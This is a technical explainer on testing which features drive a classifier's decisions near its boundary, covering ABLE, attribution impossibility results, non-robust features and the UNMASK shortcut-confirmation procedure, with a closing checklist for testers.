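*ABLE* (November 2025) keeps the sample close to the boundary by using adversarial attacks to place it there:

1. Scale every feature to a standard deviation of 1, then make 150 neighbours of the input by adding random noise no longer than 0.2.
2. Attack each neighbour until the decision changes, allowing a larger change if the first attempt fails.
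3. Attack the resulting point until the original decision returns. With more than two classes, aim for the original class so that the attack doesn't end in a third one.
4. Keep the two attacked points from each neighbour, and fit a logistic regression to these 300 points and their decisions.

Half of the points lie on each side of the boundary, however far the input is from it. Because the regression learns from decisions instead of scores, the tester should compare its coefficients with one another and not read much into their overall size, which partly reflects how tightly the pairs enclose the boundary.

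The researchers tested ABLE on six tabular datasets with three kinds of neural network, for a total of 18 classifiers. They tried four attacks and compared the results with LIME and three of its variants. GLIME samples near the input directly instead of weighting the samples afterwards, USLIME favours points where the classifier is uncertain, and CALIME is designed to preserve causal relationships between features.

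They measured fidelity by R², which is 1 if the fit reproduces every score and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average score. To measure stability, they added slight noise to the input, fitted again and compared the two lists of the five most important features. Stability is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Method | Average fidelity | Average stability |
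|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD (many gradient steps) | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with a version of DeepFool (adaptive gradient steps) | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE with FGSM (one gradient step) | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump (decisions only) | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| USLIME | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |

At least one of ABLE's four versions had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 classifiers. Having four versions gave ABLE more chances to come first, but the PGD version alone would have come first for 15. The HopSkipJump version was less faithful, though still well ahead of the baselines, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. It took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with less than half a second for the FGSM version.

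The fidelity scores for ABLE and the baselines are not directly comparable. The researchers tested ABLE on noisy copies close to the input, and each baseline on points from its own sampling procedure. A linear model is easier to fit in a small region than in a large one, so some of ABLE's lead may come from the choice of test points. ABLE's test points also surround the input, not the boundary, and the researchers illustrate how a fit can agree with the classifier on every neighbour of an input and still miss the direction of the boundary. A better test would score every method on the same fresh points near the boundary.

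The advantage in stability is smaller. ABLE's best version beat every baseline for eight classifiers, tied for four and lost for six. The car dataset has only six features, so two random lists of five features would score 0.72 on average. The stability score also doesn't depend on the signs of the coefficients, so an explanation could reverse every feature's effect and still score perfectly.

The method also handles categorical features poorly, as bisection does. All 22 features in the mushroom dataset are categories that the researchers coded as numbers, so many of the boundary points probably don't describe any possible mushroom.

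### When the boundary faces two ways

Suppose a classifier with features a and b has the logit b − a², so its boundary is the parabola b = a². The gradient is (−2a, 1). At the boundary point (1, 1) it is (−2, 1), so increasing a lowers the logit. At (−1, 1) it is (2, 1), so increasing a raises it. Both readings are correct, even though the same feature has opposite effects at two points on the same boundary.

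The input (0, 1.5) is 1.12 from each of these points, and no boundary point is closer, so a search for its closest flip point could return either one. The gradient at the input is (0, 1), which suggests that a has no effect.

A linear fit can produce any of these answers, depending on its sample. The table shows what a tester would get by adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 to each feature and fitting a linear model to the logits of a large sample.

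| Centre of the sample | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of b | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5), the input | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Both boundary points, pooled | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

ABLE would also have trouble here. Its pairs would fall about equally on the left and right sides of the parabola, so the coefficient of a would be near zero.

To detect this, a tester should collect several boundary points for each input, for example by searching in perpendicular directions, and fit a separate model in a small region around each point. Repeating the fit at the same point with a new sample shows how much the coefficients vary by chance. If a coefficient changes sign between points but not between repeats, the feature's effect depends on where the input crosses the boundary, and the tester should report the effect for each region instead of an average.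 A pooled fit that is much less faithful than the separate ones, as in the table, also suggests that effects differ between regions.

A more flexible model can describe such a bend. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) fit straight pieces joined at hinges. For the parabola, a hinge at a = 0 would allow a positive slope on the left and a negative one on the right. Across five datasets and three kinds of classifier, their method's error was on average 32% lower than LEMON's, which samples in the same way but fits a single linear model. The choice of model therefore matters as well as the sample. However, both methods sample around the input, so the result doesn't show how much hinges would help with points sampled at the boundary.

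### Attributions at nearby boundary points

A tester with access to gradients can use the gradient at a boundary point instead of fitting a local model. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compute this gradient at the closest boundary point that several attacks can find. The networks they study are linear within each of many small regions, so the gradient at the original input describes only the region around it and may not be perpendicular to any real part of the boundary.

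Because one boundary point gives only one direction, they also average the gradient along the straight line from that point to the input, then multiply each feature's average by the change in that feature. For the parabola, the line from (1, 1) to (0, 1.5) has an average gradient of (−1, 1) and a change of (−1, 0.5). The attributions are 1 for a and 0.5 for b, which add up to the input's logit of 1.5. Starting from (−1, 1) gives the same attributions, so a now matters twice as much as b from either boundary point, but the attributions no longer show which way a has to move.

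Wang and colleagues tested these methods on 1,500 photographs by measuring how much of the attribution fell inside a box around the labelled object. For an ordinary network, the gradient at the boundary and the gradient at the input both scored 47%. The averaged version scored 54%, and an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input scored 55%. The averaged version did best on three other measures based on the same boxes. But the boxes are a weak check on what the network uses, because a correct explanation of a network that relies on the background would score badly.

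### What a high fidelity score shows

A high fidelity score means that a simple model reproduces the classifier's output on a particular set of test points. In the parabola example, the fit around the input has an R² of 0.93 and assigns zero weight to *a*, yet the smallest change that flips the decision is mostly a change in *a*. The score is accurate, but it was measured on points that almost never reach the boundary.

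Different sets of coefficients can also fit with high fidelity. Burger explained a census-income classifier's decisions on 250 records with several sampling methods. Drawing a new sample in the same way changed the most important feature in 8% of cases, and shuffling each feature's values separately changed it in 20.4%. Fidelity barely changed, with an average squared error between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so a tester who reports only fidelity would miss this difference.

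The test points may also contain impossible values. In another of Burger's experiments, adding normally distributed noise to five census features produced an impossible value in about 73% of records, usually a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Burger recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of the sample and sensitivity to sampling separately, because a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another.

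Finally, fidelity measures how well the explanation agrees with the classifier, not with the truth. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much the two can differ, using a network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear model trained to copy the network matched its predictions with an R² of 0.92, but its R² for the actual costs was only 0.67. The network reached 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on them reached 0.78. The copy therefore reproduced most of the network's behavior but lost its accuracy advantage over a simple model. Fidelity also doesn't show whether an equally accurate classifier would use the same features.

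## Testing whether a sensitive feature explains the decision

A probe near the threshold produces a list of salient features, such as variable names for a bug detector. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier decides by those features and shouldn't. That conclusion combines three claims:

1. Editing the feature moves the scores of inputs near the threshold.
2. The classifier relies on the feature for ordinary inputs.
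3. The classifier is wrong to rely on it.

Suppose renaming a variable to `tmp` adds 1 to the code filter's logit. A function with a logit of −0.5 then crosses the threshold, so the first claim is true. But if most functions have logits below −4 or above 4, the name rarely changes a decision. A tester has to edit ordinary functions to support the second claim. The third claim needs evidence from outside the filter. Programmers may use `tmp` mostly in hurried code that contains more bugs, in which case the name is a useful clue.

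A feature can also matter for ordinary inputs without showing up in the probe. If the filter gives nearly every function that calls `eval` a logit of 6, few of those functions lie near the threshold, so a tester who samples there may never edit one.

Saletta and Ferretti's finding about comparison operators supports only the first claim, because they edited only functions that scored close to 0.5.

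### Why the boundary can show what a network uses

Reading features off the boundary relies on the idea that a network should have a nearby boundary only in directions that helped it separate the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested this on artificial inputs of 100 numbers each. The two classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 contained only noise. After training, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 when the search was limited to the other 99 directions, and 102 when it was limited to three of those 99.

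The contrast is clear only if the tester measures along the right directions. With three directions chosen at random from all 100, the median was 27.9, because random directions overlap slightly with the informative one. In real data, nobody knows the informative directions in advance.

For images, the researchers used spatial frequencies, which range from low ones that carry broad shapes to high ones that carry fine detail. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and much farther along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. To test whether this pattern came from the design of the networks or from the data, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For digits and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, which is strong evidence that the data caused the pattern.

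The researchers also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the filtered images. Its boundary moved far from the images along the missing frequencies, yet its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3% lower. A network trained on the original images classified 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly. This result is relevant to the second claim because the researchers altered ordinary images, not boundary inputs. Some of the drop may have occurred because the network had never seen filtered images, rather than because it relied on high frequencies. Together, the two results still show that a classifier can rely heavily on a feature that the task hardly requires.

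A distant boundary in some direction is weaker evidence, because the network may have ignored information that was there. In another artificial dataset, either of two features was enough to separate the classes. The classes differed by a small amount ε along the first feature and alternated in widely spaced bands along the second. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the second feature and almost ignored the first. When ε was above 0.5, it used only the first. It classified every test input correctly in both cases, so its accuracy didn't show which feature it used.

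### Predictive features that people can't see

A feature that moves the score may mean nothing to a person and still predict the correct label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if

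E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0,

where δ is any permitted small change. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to notice.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

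1. Take an ordinary image, such as a dog, and choose a new class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image very slightly so that an existing classifier assigns it to the new class.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
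|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the new labels may carry a little information about visible shapes, so the last row is better evidence. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will get ordinary dogs wrong. A network could do well only by learning from the invisible changes.

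A tester who finds a boundary input with a faint, meaningless-looking change therefore can't dismiss the change as noise, because it may be part of how the classifier gets ordinary images right. But it may instead exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such changes "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from changes that use predictive features. One way to tell them apart is to try the altered input on other classifiers trained separately for the same task. Ilyas and colleagues found that altered images fooled other network designs more often when those designs had also learned well from the mislabelled-looking data. They also cite an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran in which a network trained on alterations designed not to transfer between models did not become a good classifier.

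Some of these features may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that a small predictive pattern can be entangled with a larger one that people recognise, so the change looks meaningless only when viewed on its own.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A tester who edits only features people can name may confirm a real effect and still miss much of what drives the decision.

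*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use the features that a classifier uses but they can't see, if they could see them. Fine texture in an X-ray might be an early sign of disease, or it might identify the scanner of a hospital with sicker patients. The classifier's boundary would look the same in both cases, so probing it can't tell them apart. Checking whether the texture still predicts disease at other hospitals would help.

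### What attribution methods can't establish

Instead of editing inputs, many testers use an attribution method, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. They read a positive number as a sign that raising the feature raises the score, and zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that both readings can fail for methods with two properties:

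- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output for the input x minus the average output over a set of reference inputs called the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from the baseline to the input.

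The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary over an interval around x, and the baseline must include values outside the range that interests the tester. One distant training example is enough. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any given behaviour near x with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Under these conditions, consider any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near x, such as a rising and a falling output. In the worst case over all the models,

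true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate.

Guessing at random achieves equality, so the test is no better than guessing.

For example, consider two models with one feature, an input of x = 1 and a baseline of x = 0. Model A's output is f(x) = x. Model B's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The tester wants to know how the model behaves close to the input, but the attribution depends on its behavior far away.

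A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions work on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared how the output changed with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

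Attributions that change smoothly with the input can indicate the wrong change to the input near a decision boundary, where the best direction of change switches. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof of this by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven. The parabola with two equally close boundary points is an example.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate attributions for individual features fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to whole groups, which suggests that a tester should edit closely related features together as well as one by one.

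These theorems limit what a tester can infer from a summary of the model, but not what the tester can learn by editing the input and querying the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough queries will detect a real effect with near certainty, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, they estimate about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output. Testing a single named feature takes far fewer, so direct editing is usually the better method once the tester suspects a specific feature.

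### When equally accurate models disagree

An edit that flips one classifier may not flip another that is just as accurate. Gemou and colleagues built classifiers from frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an input into an embedding, and trained only a linear last layer on the task. To search for a flip, they moved each input's embedding toward the second-highest class, up to a fixed distance and number of steps. On digit recognition, two classifiers differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 65 percentage points in flip rate. On film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa were equally accurate to two decimal places, but their flip rates differed by 19 points.

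Gemou and colleagues also classify flips as supported if they end among real examples of the new class, and unsupported if they end where there are few. They measure this by the distance from the flip's end point to its 20th nearest neighbour among the real embeddings of that class. An unsupported flip is poor evidence about ordinary decisions because the nearby boundary it reveals may lie in a region that no real input reaches. A supported flip is more relevant, though its end point may still not correspond to any actual image or text.

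The distinction can also guide the search. For one handwritten 8, the ordinary search ended 11.32 from real examples of the digit 3 and did not change the decision. A version drawn toward real examples, with its step size and maximum distance rescaled, ended 6.06 away and changed the decision.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the last layer several times, each from a different random starting point. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest results.

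| Data | Encoder | Range in accuracy | Range in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Digits | ViT | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Film posters and summaries | ViT and RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.59 |

The flip rate depends on the scale of the last layer's weights as well as the boundary's position, because each step of the search is proportional to the weights of the target class. Doubling all the weights and offsets in the last layer leaves its decisions unchanged, but the search then moves twice as far per step and may find more flips before it runs out of steps. Comparisons between encoders have a similar problem, because the same maximum distance can be large in one embedding space and small in another. A tester can avoid the weight-scale problem by using the linear estimate of boundary distance, which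 is exact for a linear last layer. Gemou and colleagues found that this distance also changed when they varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, while accuracy stayed nearly the same, so some of the variation does reflect the boundary's position.

They counted flips but didn't compare which features caused them. Still, if the boundary moves this much between training runs, a ranking of features from one run may not hold for the next. A tester auditing one deployed filter can probe that filter alone, but has to repeat the probe after every update. Before blaming the training data, a tester should find the same feature in several separately trained classifiers.

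### A procedure for confirming a feature

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a procedure that starts with patterns in a dataset and tests which of them a classifier uses. Their main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on this task with three random seeds each, and then followed five steps:

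1. Define the features. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. For each one it writes a short Python expression that is true if the pattern is present.
2. Replicate the association. A program runs every expression on 5,000 examples and tests whether the feature goes with a particular label. The odds of that label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the feature as without it, and the result must hold again on a held-out 30% of the examples.
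3. Screen for reliance. Among examples that have the feature but a different correct label, the classifier must predict the feature's label more often than it does when the feature is absent.
4. Remove the feature. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the feature disappears but the correct label stays the same. The expression checks the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended answer.
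5. Compare each pair. For every original and its edited version, compute

Δp = p(edited) − p(original),

where p is the classifier's score for the feature's label. The feature counts as confirmed if the average score falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

The first step produced 625 candidates for MNLI. Removing duplicates and faulty expressions left 172, from which the researchers selected the ten that did best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision. All ten passed the screening, and the last step confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them, with score changes for BERT in percentage points.

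| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
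| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa shows why the last two steps are worthwhile. Both models learned from the same data, so an association in the data can't show which of them uses a feature.

Another advantage of executable definitions is that anyone can check them. One confirmed feature is called "contradictory absolute terms", and its expression is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". A pair can meet that rule without containing contradictory terms, so the result applies to the rule, not the name.

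Of the nine confirmed features, three are versions of word overlap and five involve negation or words such as "never", so they are not nine separate discoveries. The features often occur together, and the edits removed them together. In one published pair about temples in Nepal, a single rewrite removed four at once. The measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each feature contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

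### Reading the rejections

The feature in the last row of the table has the strongest association with its label, and the test didn't confirm it for either classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as an example of a pattern in the data that the models don't use, but there is too little data to conclude that. Removing the feature lowered BERT's score by an average of 7.4 points, more than for some of the confirmed features, but the test had only 27 pairs. The researchers calculate that a test of this size would detect an effect as large as the observed one about 34% of the time. That figure fits a p-value cutoff of 0.05. At the procedure's own cutoff of 0.01, the chance is closer to 15%, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 120 pairs.

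For sentiment in film reviews, the procedure found word lists such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" that were strongly associated with the correct label. But it confirmed none of the five features it could test on one dataset and none of the eight on another. The average changes were only 0.26 and 0.67 percentage points.

BERT may still use such words. The edits had to keep each review's sentiment, so a positive review that lost "superb" still had to express approval some other way. The result shows that BERT could recognise the approval without those words. When the researchers instead erased the features' directions from BERT's embeddings, accuracy on the second dataset fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. They attribute this to the loss of the whole sentiment signal, which is plausible. If they are right, BERT could rely heavily on what the features have in common even when the test confirms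 none of them individually. The sentiment tests used one model and one random seed.

### When language models write and check the edits

Automatic edits are cheap, and Ravuru and Srivastava put the cost of a full run on sentence pairs at under $10. But an edit that accidentally changes the correct label can look like evidence of a shortcut, because a good classifier should also lower its score after such an edit.

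One person reviewed 100 accepted edits to estimate how often this happens. The correct label was unchanged in 94 of them (45 of the 50 sentence pairs and 49 of 50 online comments from a second dataset). The errors in the sentence pairs were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which weakens a contradiction. Under a more lenient reading, all 50 pairs kept their labels.

Even a 10% error rate can matter, because the errors push the score in the same direction as a shortcut would. If a tenth of the edits change the label and each of those lowers the score by 50 points, the average falls by 5 points, which is enough to pass the 3-point limit even if there is no shortcut. A 5-point drop couldn't account for most of the 15-point effect of word overlap, but it could account for much of the 7-point effects.

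The procedure also has no comparison group of edits that leave the feature in place. The feature's label is correct for the edited examples, so the classifier's score usually starts high, and almost any rewording is more likely to lower it than raise it. A tester could ask the same language model for rewrites of similar length that keep the feature, and subtract their average effect. Some drop may also be reasonable, because even a person can find it harder to see that one sentence implies another when the two share fewer words.

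The edits also aren't a random sample, because they include only examples that GPT-4o rewrote in a way Qwen3-32B accepted. Both models are well behind the current frontier. Newer ones would probably produce cleaner edits, though people should still label a sample of them. A stronger model also wouldn't help with tone, topic or any other feature that a short expression can't define.

### Deciding whether the feature is wrong

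On the online comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, the procedure confirmed all ten features for both models. Six of them contain words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientation, and removing these lowered the score for "toxic" by 43 to 52 points in one training run of BERT. A classifier that treats the mention of a group as a sign of abuse will flag harmless comments by and about that group, so there is a good case against relying on these words.

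The feature with the largest effect, at almost 67 points, was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are a sensible reason to call a comment toxic. The procedure selects patterns by their association with a label and their effect on the score. Neither measure distinguishes an insult from the name of a religion, so a person has to judge whether a feature is a sensible reason for the label.

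For sentence pairs, the HANS test set provides outside evidence that doesn't depend on edits written by a language model. It is designed to catch classifiers that rely on overlapping words. When the two sentences shared many words but the first didn't imply the second, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. These errors show directly that relying on overlap harms accuracy, at least for BERT.

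### Retraining against a confirmed feature

If a feature causes errors, retraining the classifier to rely on it less should reduce them. Ravuru and Srivastava used their expressions to group the training examples by label and by whether each feature was present, then made the groups equal in size and retrained on them. Three versions of this method reduced the measured effect of removing the features by 60% to 62% for BERT. A different method, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the features, reduced it by 52% on average, but the results varied widely between runs.

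Lower sensitivity sometimes came with lower accuracy. Retraining only BERT's last layer reduced the effect by 62%, but accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell by 3.4 percentage points. In the group where BERT did worst, accuracy fell from 62% to 38%. A classifier can become less sensitive to a feature by becoming less sensitive to everything, so a tester who checks only that the effect shrank might approve a worse model.

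The best method for HANS was a variant that trains the classifier alongside a simple model and reweights the groups. It raised BERT's overall accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and its accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs from 9.5% to 55.5%, with large differences between random seeds. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5% overall, gained about four points. On the comments, retraining only the last layer worked best, raising BERT's accuracy in its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%.

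Making a classifier rely less on a feature can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With the simple-model method on comments, the groups from *UNMASK* gave better accuracy on harmless comments than simpler ways of choosing features, but worse accuracy on toxic comments. This was true for comments about each of the eight groups of people in the data. Whoever runs the filter has to decide which error is worse.

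### Checks for a suspected feature

A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on the wrong feature can work through these checks in order. The ones that take the least work come first, and several of them can end the inquiry.

1. Write the feature as a rule that a program can run. Read some of the inputs that match it and some that don't, and fix the rule if it catches the wrong ones.
2. Add and remove the feature in inputs near the threshold, and compare the change in logit with that from neutral edits of about the same size. If the two are similar, even the first claim is unsupported.
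3. Repeat the edits on a random sample of ordinary inputs. Choose the number of originals in advance so that the test can detect the smallest effect that would matter, and have people label a sample of the edits without seeing the scores. If the edits rarely change the decision, the second claim is unsupported.
4. Find real inputs in which the feature points to one label and the correct label is another. If the classifier's errors are concentrated there, its reliance on the feature is doing harm.
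5. Ask people who know the task whether the feature should affect the answer, and check whether it still predicts the correct label in data from another source. A predictive feature may still be unacceptable, for example if it is a person's religion.
6. Run the same edits on several classifiers trained with different random seeds. If only one responds, the training data alone probably isn't the cause.
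7. If the feature needs fixing, retrain the classifier and test it with newly written edits. Compare its accuracy for each combination of feature and label before and after, and keep the old version if the new one has only become less responsive.
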